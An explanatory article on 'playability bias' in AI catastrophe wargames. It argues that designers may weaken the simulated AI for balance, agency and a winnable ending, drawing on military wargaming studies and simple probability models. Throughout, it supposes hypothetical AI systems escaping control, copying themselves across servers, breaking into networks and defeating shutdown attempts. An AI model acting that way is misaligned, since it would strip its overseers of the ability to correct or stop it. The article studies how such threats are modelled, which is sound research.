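# Playability bias in AI catastrophe wargames and tabletop exercises

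## What are AI catastrophe exercises, and why might they mislead?

An AI catastrophe exercise is a game or structured discussion in which people act out a crisis caused by advanced AI. Participants take roles such as US president or head of an AI company, receive news of an emergency, and decide how to respond. The format comes from military wargames, which date to late eighteenth-century Prussia, and researchers have applied it to AI since about 2017.

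In a typical exercise, a dozen people spend four hours in a room acting out the arrival of AI that surpasses human ability. They end up keeping control of it, losing it, or starting a war over it. A participant, journalist or forecaster later cites the ending as a reason for hope or fear. But the designer also had to make the exercise work as a game, with fairly matched sides, choices that matter, and a good result that stays within reach long enough to hold people's interest. The real future need not have these features, and they are easier to provide if the AI is weaker than the designer expects it to be. "Playability bias" is the hypothesis that designers do weaken the AI, and that people therefore fare better in exercises than they would in reality.

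### Who runs the exercises, and who attends

The exercise *Intelligence Rising* dates back to 2017, according to its page on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the centre, visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI, which "did not end well". He and colleagues at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University then built their own free-form role-play, which became a structured game in 2019. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports that by early 2020 the team had tried it at more than thirty events with between three and seventy people. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on another 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and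 July 2024. Participants have included successive cohorts of AI doctoral students and leading AI laboratories.

A second group of designers came from forecasting. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. According to its *About Us* page, it has run a four-hour exercise for eight to fourteen people more than thirty times, with participants including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027 of the group's published scenario, just after a US company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy.

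RAND, the American policy research organisation, followed in 2025 with its "Day After AGI" series. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition; roughly, it means AI that matches people at every intellectual task.) *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with analysts and current and former US officials, including former deputy secretaries. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants in total, about a virus that AI had helped to create. The newest report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 16 November 2026. It covers 26 games about economic disruption, played between April 2025 and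 May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page puts the total number of its simulations in the hundreds.

Smaller exercises have also multiplied. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a crisis simulation at a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington, with teams playing the CIA, the State Department, China and others. In 2026 D. Scott Phoenix tested a game called The Endgame on about forty players in Berkeley before taking it to a conference of AI executives. AI companies now hold their own exercises. In October, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately gaming out the political revolt that might follow an AI disaster, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI confirmed that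 its teams work through a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. As Curi describes them, these sessions start after the disaster, so they deal more with Congress and the public than with whether people could have beaten the AI.

### Parts and kinds

Most exercises share five parts, including a scenario, roles and turns. The scenario describes the world at the start. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, for example, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who launched it. Each participant has a role, which determines whose interests they pursue. The structured version of Intelligence Rising that Avin and colleagues described in 2020 has eight roles, two each for the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn in that version represents a year or two, while a week passes between the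 two turns of Robot Insurgency.

An umpire then decides what the players' actions lead to. In the structured version of Intelligence Rising, dice determine whether a research project succeeds, and a team rolls one die for each unit of "talent" it has assigned to the project. In the earlier free-form version, nearly every outcome depended on the umpire's own view of how the world works. The exercise ends with a debrief, in which the umpire reveals whatever was secret, and the players discuss what surprised them and record where they think the umpire ruled wrongly. Avin and colleagues consider the debrief crucial because it lets players challenge the umpire's biases and gaps in knowledge.

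Several of these points can affect how strong the AI is in the game. The scenario sets what the AI can do, and the length of a turn sets how much it can do before anyone can respond. The umpire decides whether an attack succeeds or a shutdown order works. A designer who expects AI to be very powerful could therefore describe it that way in the briefing papers and still run a game in which it acts slowly.

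Exercises differ in how much players can change events and in what an ending can mean. Discussion exercises, such as RAND's Robot Insurgency, are at one extreme. RAND wrote both turns beforehand, so whatever the players recommend after the cyberattack, they next learn that uncontrolled AI agents are spreading through the world's digital systems. The players talk for two hours while a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor prompts them and notetakers record what they wanted and lacked. Nobody wins, so the exercise has no human win rate to distort, although the scenario can still make the threat milder or harsher than its writers expect.

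A role-play with free actions gives players more power because they may attempt anything they can think of. The umpire decides the result, so events respond to the players only through one person's judgement of what would work.

A wargame proper also has an opponent who responds. Human opponents are common, as in Intelligence Rising, where the American and Chinese teams compete throughout. Having an opponent play the AI is a separate design choice. The Endgame had a faction of three called "The AI", but some playtesters could not tell whether it represented a superintelligence or criminals with a stolen model. That confusion matters if someone later interprets the result as a contest between humanity and machines.

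### What an exercise is for

People run these events for several reasons, often more than one at a time. The most common is teaching. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wants Intelligence Rising to make radical advances in AI feel plausible to policy staff and students, and to pass on lessons from research on AI governance. Another reason is to explore what could happen. Designers hope that players with conflicting interests will come up with futures and options that no expert would have reached alone. RAND uses its exercises to find gaps in preparation, including judgements officials would struggle to make, capabilities they would wish for, and plans somebody should already have written.

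The fourth and riskiest reason to run these exercises is estimation, which means treating what happened in the room as evidence of what would probably happen outside it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario whose stated goal is predictive accuracy, lists wargames among its inputs, alongside trend extrapolation and expert feedback. *AI 2040*, a 2026 policy plan from the AI Futures Project, also lists tabletop exercises among its inputs. The press has drawn stronger conclusions from less evidence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* said that six years of Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition.

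Role-play can help people predict decisions in conflicts. Avin and colleagues cite work by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong in which both experts and novices forecast such decisions very poorly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's place. Groups that acted out the conflict came much closer to what the real parties had decided. Because this work tested predictions about people, it supports using an exercise to guess how a president and a chief executive will bargain, but it lends little support to guesses about whether a superhuman system could evade them both.

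Suppose a designer lets the AI act once per turn, like every other player, but believes a real AI would act thousands of times as often. A student playing the game can still learn who holds which powers and why rivals find it hard to cooperate, and the slower pace may even help. The game misleads the student only if they also come away with an impression of how likely different outcomes are.

An exercise that looks for gaps still works reasonably well when the AI is slowed down. Players in Robot Insurgency thought the US government had little ability to shut down infected machinery. If officials cannot do that against a slow opponent, they cannot do it against a fast one either, so the gap is real. But a plan that works against the slow AI may still fail against a faster one. Exercises that explore options have a similar problem, because some of the promising options will be promising only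 against a weak opponent.

An exercise used to estimate how often humans would win can mislead if its AI is unrealistically slow, because the AI's strength strongly affects the answer. Playing more games does little to fix this. With thirty independent runs and a human win rate of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error from chance alone is about 18 percentage points on either side. Three hundred runs would cut the margin to about six points, but if every run used the same slow AI, the estimate would still describe the wrong situation.

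### The hypothesis

An exercise needs playability, which is whatever lets people run it, follow it and stay engaged in the time they have. Ross Gruetzemacher, a co-creator of Intelligence Rising, told Axios that people in the online games tend to lose interest or start working on e-mail, and that attempts to shorten the game had failed. Later versions added victory conditions and simplified technology development and the handling of unusual actions.

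The hypothesis is that such pressures lead designers to portray an AI weaker than the one they themselves expect, because weakening the AI is the easy way to satisfy each of them. Balance means giving each side a real chance of reaching its goals, which is hard if one side is vastly more capable. Player agency means that participants' choices change the outcome, which they can't do if the AI has already won by the second turn. A winnable arc keeps a good ending possible until late in the exercise, so the AI must not rule it out early.

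The comparison with the designers' own expectations is important because nobody has observed a real AI takeover. Suppose that, before the first run, the designers would privately give people a 20 per cent chance of keeping control from the opening scenario, and that people then keep control in 60 per cent of runs. The 40-point gap would be suspicious, but it would not all be playability bias. Some of it could come from luck, from players who are more alert to AI risk than real officials, or from designers whose estimate was too pessimistic. Playability bias is only the share that results from choices made to keep the game playable.

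Designers do not always give in to the pressure to make their games playable. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, written by a game designer who played The Endgame and set out to improve on it, calls for "some kind of a win state to make the game actually satisfying to play" and says that data, public education and fun arguably compete as goals. Yet it also rejects a level playing field between humanity and the AI as boring and unhelpful, and proposes an AI that becomes virtually unstoppable once it has advanced far enough. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they sped up the arrival of advanced AI in their game partly "to create a more engaging and dramatic setting". That change distorts the scenario for the sake of playability, but it makes the technology more formidable.

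Three different claims tend to travel under the one label, and they need different evidence.

- Some individual exercises weaken the AI in order to stay playable. A designer's notes or a frank admission could establish this for a given game.
- Exercises do so on average, by enough to shift the human win rate. Showing this would take a collection of exercises with recorded endings, the designers' prior estimates, and ideally runs of the same scenario with a stronger and a weaker AI.
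- Audiences draw wrong conclusions as a result. This depends on what readers and participants come to believe, so the evidence would have to come from them.

No published study has measured the effect in any of these senses. One claim can also be true when another is false. A heavily weakened AI need not mislead anyone if the umpire explains the choice afterwards, as Avin and colleagues say they do with their compressed timeline at every debrief. An audience can also misread an exercise without such distortion. In *The Day After 2*, a critique of the Axios report on company exercises, Lawson (2026) argues that news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of a threat, a habit he traces through thirty years of debate about cybersecurity. If he is right, news of an exercise is at least as likely to leave readers too frightened as too reassured, whatever the designers did to the AI.

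## What do professional wargamers know about playability distorting results?

The hypothesis assumes that designers want a balanced game, and professional wargamers have good reason to dispute this. Hobby games need balance because people play them for fun and give up on a game that one side always wins. A navy that pays for a wargame wants to find out whether its plan would work, so it needs an enemy as strong as the real one. Seventeen experienced wargamers met in 2017 to discuss what makes a game valid, and one of their recommendations was "Do not guarantee victory to Blue", meaning the home side. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) also insists that organisers should not call an event a wargame if it isn't one.

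Some professionals see more value in losing. Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game* quotes Jeremy Sepinsky, lead wargame designer at the American research organisation CNA, as calling winning "the wrong way to look at wargaming". A loss shows how your systems will fail, while a win shows one path to success that depends on countless choices going the same way again.

Hobby designers don't always weaken the stronger side. Weuve, Perla and colleagues note in *Wargame Pathologies* (2004) that many historical games judge players against what really happened. The German player may win even with every city in ruins, as long as Berlin holds out until October 1945. An AI exercise could follow the same principle and keep the AI as strong as its designer expects.

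The objection is right about balance, but professional designers face other pressures that can have a similar effect. They have a fixed number of days, and their players are busy and lose interest. The sponsor may hope for a particular answer, and real troops may be waiting for the next phase.

### How professional games fail

*Wargame Pathologies* came from a joint project by staff of CNA and the US Naval War College on how military games go wrong. They began by recalling games that had failed, but decided this approach lacked a theoretical basis. So they took a list of the parts of a wargame from a book by Perla and extended it to ten: objectives, scenario, database, models, rules and procedures, infrastructure, participants, analysis, culture and environment, and audience. They describe each part's function, list the ways it can fail and suggest questions for the designer to ask.

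They call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, and they call anything that prevents this a pathology. They acknowledge that a healthy game can still do harm. A teaching exercise with a slowed-down AI would count as healthy, even if a forecaster later cited its ending as evidence.

Several of the failures come from fitting a game into the time available. A scenario may be too large for players to weigh their options, or too short to show what their decisions led to. It may also offer fewer options than reality would, even though the game's objectives don't require this. Models, the tables and formulas that turn moves into results, may be too simple for the question or may come from a game about something else. A crude model of air combat can be good enough for a game about supplies but wrong for one about air combat. Umpires who don't know a model's limits may trust it too much.

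The failures involving players come closest to the hypothesis. Bored players make mischief or drop out of their roles, and players who feel they have no control behave in much the same way. Weuve and colleagues write that players enjoy a game less if decisions seem arbitrary or if they "lose the game without knowing why". They add that an uncertain outcome lets players feel that their decisions have an impact. A superhuman AI might well beat people in ways they could not understand, so a designer who modelled it faithfully would risk creating a problem that professionals try to avoid. However, the study does not recommend weakening the opponent in response.

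Culture and audience can distort play even if no one changes the rules. Players avoid moves that would offend their own service or agency, and they behave differently if they know who will read the report. In an AI exercise, this could help the AI rather than the human side. For example, an official might hesitate to order the seizure of a data centre in front of the company's staff.

The catalogue is based on the experience of seven practitioners, who did not record how often each failure occurs or which side it helps. It is good evidence that professionals recognise these pressures, but it does not show how much these pressures affect results.

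Weuve and colleagues also print the essay that started their discussion, in which Robert Rubel of the Naval War College points out that a military game, unlike a chess game, ends on a date fixed in advance. If play falls behind, the director almost always skips ahead to the phase the sponsor wants to see. The umpires must then assume what the players would have decided in between, and the game becomes "a sort of story told by the umpires". Rubel thought reports rarely, if ever, admitted this. Skipping time could distort a game even more if the opponent is fast. For example, the designers of RAND's Robot Insurgency had to decide how far uncontrolled AI agents would get in the week between its two turns.

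### What an outcome can prove

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning that a game can point to possibilities and potential cause-and-effect links but cannot truly predict. How much the outcome means depends on how the game decides results. In a "rigidly assessed" game, fixed rules and tables settle every move. If they represent reality well, an analyst can work backwards from the outcome to learn why it happened.

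In a "freely assessed" game, umpires decide the results and must also consider the time left and the sponsor's aims. They may choose the situation the next turn requires, then work out what could plausibly have led to it. Rubel values such games for finding defects in plans but rules out using them to see "who would win".

Many AI exercises rely on an umpire's judgement or a script, so by Rubel's standard their human win rates would be weak evidence even if nobody had weakened the AI. Pooling the results of many exercises would not help much. Rubel imagines two naval games in which several ships of the same type sink. In one, the umpires examined the ships' defences closely, while in the other they sank ships so that the staff would have losses to report and respond to. An analyst who counted both games as evidence that the ship was vulnerable would be wrong.

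Rubel also describes a game that made the home side look too effective because play had to move quickly. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, the home side, Blue, was on the brink of war and had to act fast to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small group of experts working for the umpires played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made quick, aggressive decisions that allowed Blue's commanders to strike first and win overwhelmingly. The official assessment praised how computer networks had sped up command. Rubel, who observed the game, thought the portrayal of national leadership was so unrealistic that it invalidated this conclusion. An AI exercise would have the same flaw if its president could approve in ten minutes something a real government would argue about for weeks. The human side would then do too well even if the AI's strength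 were realistic.

### Who steers the game

Some distortions come from people with more authority than the designer. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, identifies three groups who interfere: the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. He once watched a senior leader and the sponsor's representative change the design in the middle of a major game, over the director's objections, so analysts could no longer compare play before and after the change. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game during play and damaged the results for the four-star officer who had commissioned it.

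Downes-Martin argues that such people have a conflict of interest. He cites three risk factors found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment precisely. All three may be present in an important wargame, though Downes-Martin and colleagues add that risk factors do not prove wrongdoing. They advise designers to keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that surprising results are easier to accept, but not to let those preconceptions drive the design.

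In AI exercises this pressure could push results in either direction. An organisation known for warning about AI may also think it already knows that the AI wins. A sponsor who wants to show that a government plan works would have an incentive to reach the opposite result.

### Two famous reversals

Before Japan attacked Midway in June 1942, the staff of its Combined Fleet wargamed the operation. In the game, American aircraft from Midway sank a Japanese carrier, and the umpires put it back. Historians have treated this as a symptom of "victory disease", the overconfidence of a navy that kept winning. Rubel defends the umpires because a lucky dice roll had given the hit to level bombers, which had generally proved ineffective against ships. He compares it with a student game in which a small fleet hammered a larger one after five lucky rolls in a row, at odds of roughly three in ten thousand.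 When a game is played only once, there are no other runs to compare such a fluke with.

Rubel thinks the Japanese planners made their serious mistake when someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed theirs during the raid on Midway. The planners seem to have ignored the question. Their plan depended on surprise, and they had no time to write another. They did not even add searches in the direction from which an ambush might come. In the real battle, American carriers were waiting there, and Japan lost four carriers.

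Rubel's source is a 1955 book by Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese naval aviator looking back after a defeat. If his account is accurate, restoring the carrier made the game more realistic, and the planners did it to protect their plan, so Midway is a poor example of playability bias.

Millennium Challenge 2002 is a better example. The US military ran this $250 million exercise to test a concept called "rapid decisive operations". Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the opposing force. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), Red used unconventional means, including attacks from commercial ships, to defeat a simulated US Navy battle group in ten minutes.

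The umpires then restored most of the fleet, as Van Riper described in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. A retired officer with thirty years' experience of surface warfare had assessed the damage, but the umpires ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that they based their figures on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". A flaw in the simulation had kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft, but when the retired officer removed every hit by those missiles, it saved only one ship, the cruiser Antietam.

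Most of Van Riper's complaints concern moves that the umpires prevented, often for mundane reasons. Red could not begin significant attacks at night because there were too few staff for a second shift. It could not shoot down transport planes because the computer scheduling Blue's deployment could not stop and restart. The exercise also skipped seventeen days in which Red had planned to lay mines and attack arriving ships. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's forces, explaining that the simulation had to match the live events. The umpires later scripted the surrender of two islands because Blue lacked the strength to take all four. When Blue could not find Red's commander, the umpires scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

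Van Riper had called the exercise rigged, and his is one side's account, with passages blacked out. But he usually gives the umpires' reasons, and he grades each problem by its effect on the assessment. He dismisses some as minor, including news coverage biased towards Blue. His account suggests that shortages of staff and computing power, and a timetable tied to live troops, can favour one side even if nobody intends it.

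General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the restart. He argued that if he were killed on the first day, he would sit idle for the next thirteen, whereas reviving him would give the military thirteen more days of experiment.

### Why restored ships can teach but not prove

Pace's defence is sound as an argument about training. A crew that dies on the first morning gets little practice afterwards, so an instructor has good reason to revive it. But NATO's wargaming handbook separates learning wargames from analytical ones. Appleget, Kline and Burks make a similar distinction, in which an educational game produces a better player and an analytic game produces findings for a sponsor.

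The same decision invalidates an estimate of Blue's chance of winning. Suppose Blue cannot win without its fleet. Its chance of winning is then the chance that the fleet survives the first attack, multiplied by the chance that Blue wins if it does. Restoring the ships sets the first number to one. If the fleet has a 20 per cent chance of surviving, and Blue then has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the true chance of victory is 16 per cent. A long series of games that always restored the fleet would give an estimate of 80 per cent.

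The later phases of Millennium Challenge might still have shown what would happen if the fleet survived, but only if Red could keep fighting freely. Once the exercise director took control of Red's forces, the exercise could not show that either.

An umpire in an AI exercise faces the same choice if the AI wins in the first hour. Letting the human players recover may make the rest of the exercise more useful to them, but if they go on to win, that is not evidence that people would have won without the umpire's help.

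### Errors with other causes

Wargames also go wrong for reasons unrelated to playability. Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, examined declassified rules from 1896 to the Cold War, along with commercial games about Ukraine, and found significant errors. In four Cold War games he compared, a Soviet T-62 tank's chance of hitting and destroying a stationary British Chieftain at 750 metres ranged from 6 to 96 per cent. Turn length cannot explain the gap, because the highest figure was for a single shot and the lowest for a thirty-second turn.

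Curry mostly blames faulty intelligence and data. The Naval War College's 1936 rules missed the range and power of Japan's Long Lance torpedo because American intelligence did not know about it. The college's games also gave aircraft a minor role and assumed a decisive battle between big ships. The games were still useful. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said in 1950 that they had prepared the navy for everything in the war with Japan except kamikaze attacks.

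Errors can also make the enemy too strong. A Soviet tank division had about 250 supply vehicles before 1973 and 1,500 in 1980. Curry calculates that an invasion of western Europe with the smaller number would have run out of supplies in three days, but he found no sign that NATO's wargames reflected this. Most of the records are still secret or lost, so he may have missed games that did. Rubel's essay on wargame failures describes a RAND simulation that rated Blue's aircraft at only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. The figure apparently dated from before night-vision goggles, and programmers had missed it while updating other parts of the simulation. His staff found the mistake only after Blue's players kept complaining.

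A judgment that a game was wrong can depend on when it is made. Curry faults a 2003 board game for assuming that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops into Ukraine and that NATO would respond with an equal force. The war that began in 2014 was much smaller. But in February 2022, two years after his article, Russia invaded with roughly that many troops, although NATO did not send troops to fight.

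An error in the humans' favour is therefore not enough to show playability bias, because the designers of an exercise that underrates the AI may simply not have known better. Curry does describe one error that comes from a game's physical setting. In a tactical trainer used by the British Army, soldiers sit together in a computer laboratory, so they pass on orders and regroup after storming a building much faster than they could in battle. An AI exercise that seats a president, a general and a company head at one table may give them a similar advantage.

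### When nobody knows what a weapon does

Cyber wargames are the closest professional parallel to AI exercises because their designers must also represent weapons whose effects are hard to model. In *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (Atlantic Council, 2021), Nina Kollars and Benjamin Schechter use the framework of *Wargame Pathologies* to explain why these games fail, and they identify two underlying problems.

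One problem for designers of cyber wargames is that networks change with every update and new device, whereas designers of a naval game can assume that the ocean will behave as it did last time. The Naval War College ran a game about critical infrastructure in 2017 and again in 2019, and by the second run the financial sector appeared to have moved rapidly to cloud computing. The other problem is that knowledge is scattered. Security companies hold detailed data about attacks on their clients, while the Defense Department keeps its own data in separate, highly classified programmes. Designers therefore lack the kind of agreed table of effects for a cyberweapon that they would have for a missile.

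A cyber wargame's scenario cannot include every network and dependency, and simplifying it may remove something that would have changed the game. Without reliable data, umpires sometimes have to invent effects on the spot. Players from different specialities use different jargon, so they may understand an attack's effects differently. Some designers give players cards that represent cyberweapons, which let the game proceed, but the weapons' effects remain just as uncertain.

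AI exercises share these difficulties whenever the AI attacks computer systems. They also face another, because nobody has data on an AI far more capable than any human. An umpire who must invent a result can choose one that keeps the game going, and no one in the room can prove it wrong, so playability bias is possible but not certain. Kollars and Schechter warn that bad estimates of cyber effects can create too much or too little confidence in cyber moves.

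### Would more detail help?

Sepinsky (2021), in *Is It a Wargame?*, argues against making realism the goal, even though adding more of it is the natural response to all these errors. Some of the most rigorous games he took part in had little lasting influence on their sponsors, while many games he built in a short time led sponsors to think hard about their plans. He warns against games like The Campaign for North Africa, a board game that reputedly takes ten players nearly 1,500 hours. Detail that bores the players can do more harm than good. He thinks what surrounds a game matters more, including who hears about its lessons and what research follows.

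Sepinsky measures success by whether players and sponsors are better equipped afterwards. That is a reasonable test for teaching and planning, but an exercise can pass it and still give a false picture of who would win. He acknowledges this danger, writing that tensions arise if the Defense Department mistakes a game that merely prompted discussion for one with carefully tested rules.

Rubel says a game should be as faithful to reality as possible, but should leave out details that have no clear connection to its purpose and might obscure its lessons. By that test, a game about whether people would keep control of an AI has to include how quickly the AI copies itself, because that could decide the result.

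## How could balance, player agency and a winnable ending weaken the AI?

A designer who includes self-copying in the rules must also choose a rate. Suppose the designer expects an escaped AI to make ten thousand copies of itself in a week, but at that rate the AI wins the first trial run before lunch. For the second trial, the designer cuts the number to ten. The designer may have made this change only to give twelve players something to do for the afternoon, not to reassure anyone.

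*Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods* (Jaffe, 2013), a doctoral thesis in computer science, describes this loop of playing, analysing and adjusting as the traditional way to balance a game. An exercise can end up far from what its designer expected without anyone deciding to distort it, because each change responds to a reasonable complaint from the last test group. Players may complain that the sides were mismatched, that nothing they did mattered or that the game ended too soon, and each complaint could lead the designer to change the AI in a different way.

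### Balance: trimmed abilities and middling odds

In Jaffe's summary, David Sirlin, a designer of competitive games, calls a game fair if equally skilled players have an equal chance of winning, even when they start with different resources. Sirlin wants designers to weaken the "god tier", meaning characters so powerful that picking one almost settles the match. The fighting game Super Smash Bros. Brawl had one such character among thirty-five, and he dominated the tournaments that did not ban him. A superhuman AI fits this description, so a designer who thinks this way would probably start by weakening it.

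Participants may not notice that the AI has been weakened, because its power has many components. When the makers of the shooting game Halo 3 found that players were using its sniper rifle almost exclusively, they could have changed its reload time, its ammunition, the pause between shots or other properties. They looked for a change that would curb the rifle without removing its main strength. An exercise designer could likewise reduce the number of computers the AI can reach and leave its other abilities alone. According to *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI abilities in the AI Futures Project's exercise rise at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. The forecast determines how capable the AI becomes, but someone still has to decide what it can achieve against a government with those abilities.

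Some hobby designers have less choice about balance. Russell, in *Lean and Balance*, recalls a publisher whose contract treated an unbalanced wargame as a breach. One way Russell balances a game is to pick a conflict that ended inconclusively, which requires no false rules. An AI exercise can do the same by starting with an AI that is only slightly better than people, or one that people have caught early. Every ruling might then be realistic, but the human win rate would still mislead anyone who applied it to advanced AI in general.

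Wargamespace's *Diablo is in the details* calls victory conditions the "great balancers" of wargames. They can mislead readers even if the AI stays at full strength. If the human team could win by delaying a takeover for two years, a newspaper report that humans won half the time would wrongly suggest that they had prevented a takeover in half the games.

Dice can balance a game without the umpire intending it. Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a set of slides from the UK Defence Academy, puts cyber operations and influence in an "unmeasurable" category, alongside politics and morale. An umpire who has to invent the odds for such actions may use an ordinary six-sided die. Short of certainty, the best odds it can give the AI are five in six, or 83 per cent. Suppose a takeover needs five successful steps, and the umpire thinks the AI would succeed at each one 99 times in 100 but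 still wants a roll. The AI would complete all five steps 95 per cent of the time at the umpire's odds, but only 40 per cent of the time at the die's.

Dice cause a different problem when the umpire is unsure what the AI can do. Rubel argues that a die roll is no valid substitute for the parts of reality a game leaves out. Suppose an umpire thinks the AI is equally likely to be able to break into every military network or none. The AI then has a 50 per cent chance of taking four networks out of four. If the umpire rolls separately for each network at even odds, that chance falls to 6 per cent, because the rolls simulate an AI that breaks into half the networks on average. If the AI needs only one of the four networks, separate rolls raise its chance from 50 to 94 per cent. Rolling this way therefore hurts an AI whose plan requires every step to work and helps one that needs only a single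 success.

### Player agency: equal turns and forbidden moves

Sirlin also asks that players have meaningful choices throughout a game, by which he means options that differ materially and are not worthless. Jesse Schell, another designer whom Jaffe discusses, gives the example of a meaningless choice in a racing game with fifty cars that all drive the same way. A strong AI can make a president's choices similarly meaningless. Once it has copied itself to servers in thirty countries, negotiating, regulating and trying to shut it down may all lead to the same ending. A designer who wants the decision to matter can forbid the copying, or delay it until the players have had a turn to prevent it.

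Rubel writes that umpires sometimes bar Red, the opposing team, from reasonable moves to shape the game, and that Red's players may then become cynical and stop trying. The pressure to hold back is stronger when the opponent is on the umpire's staff. Weuve and colleagues count it as a failure when such a player forgets whom they are working for and starts "playing to win" in inappropriate ways. That is sensible advice for a training game, but a facilitator who plays the AI under the same understanding will hold back whenever a decisive move would spoil the session. Any person would also find it difficult to act as a superior mind.

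The number of steps the AI can take per turn matters at least as much as which moves it is permitted. Suppose its plan has ten steps, each depending on the result of the one before. If the AI takes one step per turn, as the human players do, they get nine opportunities to respond before the plan is complete. If it takes all ten in one turn, they get none, even though the AI is equally clever in both versions. The designer has a practical reason to prefer the slower version, because human players need time to confer, and with a realistic ratio of machine decisions to human ones they would spend the game listening to the facilitator read out results.

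Players may also know too much. *Ananda Gupta – Principal Game Designer at Riot Games*, an essay for military readers, gives the example of Andean Abyss, part of a popular series of board games about counterinsurgency. The game is set in Colombia in the 1990s, and all players know exactly which areas contain guerrillas. They don't need a system for tracking hidden movement, but the game loses one of the main difficulties of fighting an insurgency. An AI exercise would help its human players in the same way if it gave them a map of every computer running the AI. This would make for a better discussion, because they could spend their time deciding what to shut down instead of on a search that might never end.

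Gupta's own game, Twilight Struggle, suggests that designers can do without such gifts. Its two players lead the United States and the Soviet Union through the Cold War, and Gupta wanted them to feel "incomplete agency". The rules penalize a player who carries out fewer military operations than the rival, and many cards trigger events that help the other side. Beginners often feel overwhelmed, which Gupta and his co-designer counted as a success. People will accept a good deal of helplessness if they understand its cause and still have difficult decisions to make. Designers may therefore be tempted to restrain the AI to give players agency, but they don't have to.

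### A winnable ending: protected turns and a fixed finish

Jaffe notes that designers must also consider how long a game continues after its outcome has become clear. In an exercise with senior officials, an early AI victory wastes an afternoon that took months to arrange. The simplest remedy is to rule out early defeat, either by making the AI's first attempts fail or by having the umpire turn them into alarming near misses.

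Suppose, using invented numbers, that a game has four turns, and in each one the AI has a 30 per cent chance of decisive success if people are still in control. People then have a 70 per cent chance of surviving each turn they reach, so they survive all four in 24 per cent of games (0.7⁴). The AI wins the other 76 per cent.

If the designer protects the first three turns, the AI can win only in the fourth, so it wins 30 per cent of games and people win 70 per cent, even though the AI is as strong in that turn as before. Milder protection also lowers the AI's win rate, to 66 per cent if only the first turn is protected and 51 per cent if the first two are.

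Designers have an understandable reason to block the AI from winning early. Without that protection, three games in ten would end in the first turn, and about half would be over by the midpoint. A designer could compensate by carrying the AI's blocked attempts over to the fourth turn, which would raise its chance of success in that turn to 76 per cent and keep the overall result accurate. But players who had spent three turns building defences would then be very likely to lose in the final turn, and some would feel cheated.

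A fixed finishing time can favour people even if the designer doesn't protect any turns. If people win by still being in control at the end, the AI loses if it hasn't taken control by then. A game covering six months rules out a strategy in which the AI spends years making itself indispensable before it takes any risk.

Rubel observes that players are also more aggressive than real commanders, partly because they don't have to provide for any "tomorrow" after the last move. A president in an AI exercise could cut the power to every large data centre in the final turn without having to deal with the effects on the hospitals and banks that relied on them. But recklessness can also hurt the players' own side. Rubel recalls that in Cold War games the home side often lost groups of amphibious ships because players had left them in exposed positions.

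### What tuning does to the evidence

A simple model shows how tuning a game towards an even contest affects the evidence it provides. Let *p* be the real chance that humans win and *q* their chance of winning in the game. Let λ (lambda) be the strength of the tuning, from 0 (no tuning) to 1 (complete tuning).

The model uses odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 10 per cent chance corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The logarithm of the odds, called the logit, is zero for an even contest, negative for an underdog and positive for a favourite. Tuning shrinks it towards zero:

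logit *q* = (1 − λ) logit *p*

With λ = 0, the game reproduces humans' real chance of winning. With λ = 1, the logit is always zero, so humans win half the games whatever their real chance. With λ = 0.5, the logit halves, which takes the square root of the odds. If *p* is 0.1, the odds of a human win rise from 1:9 to 1:3, so *q*, the win rate in the game, is 0.25.

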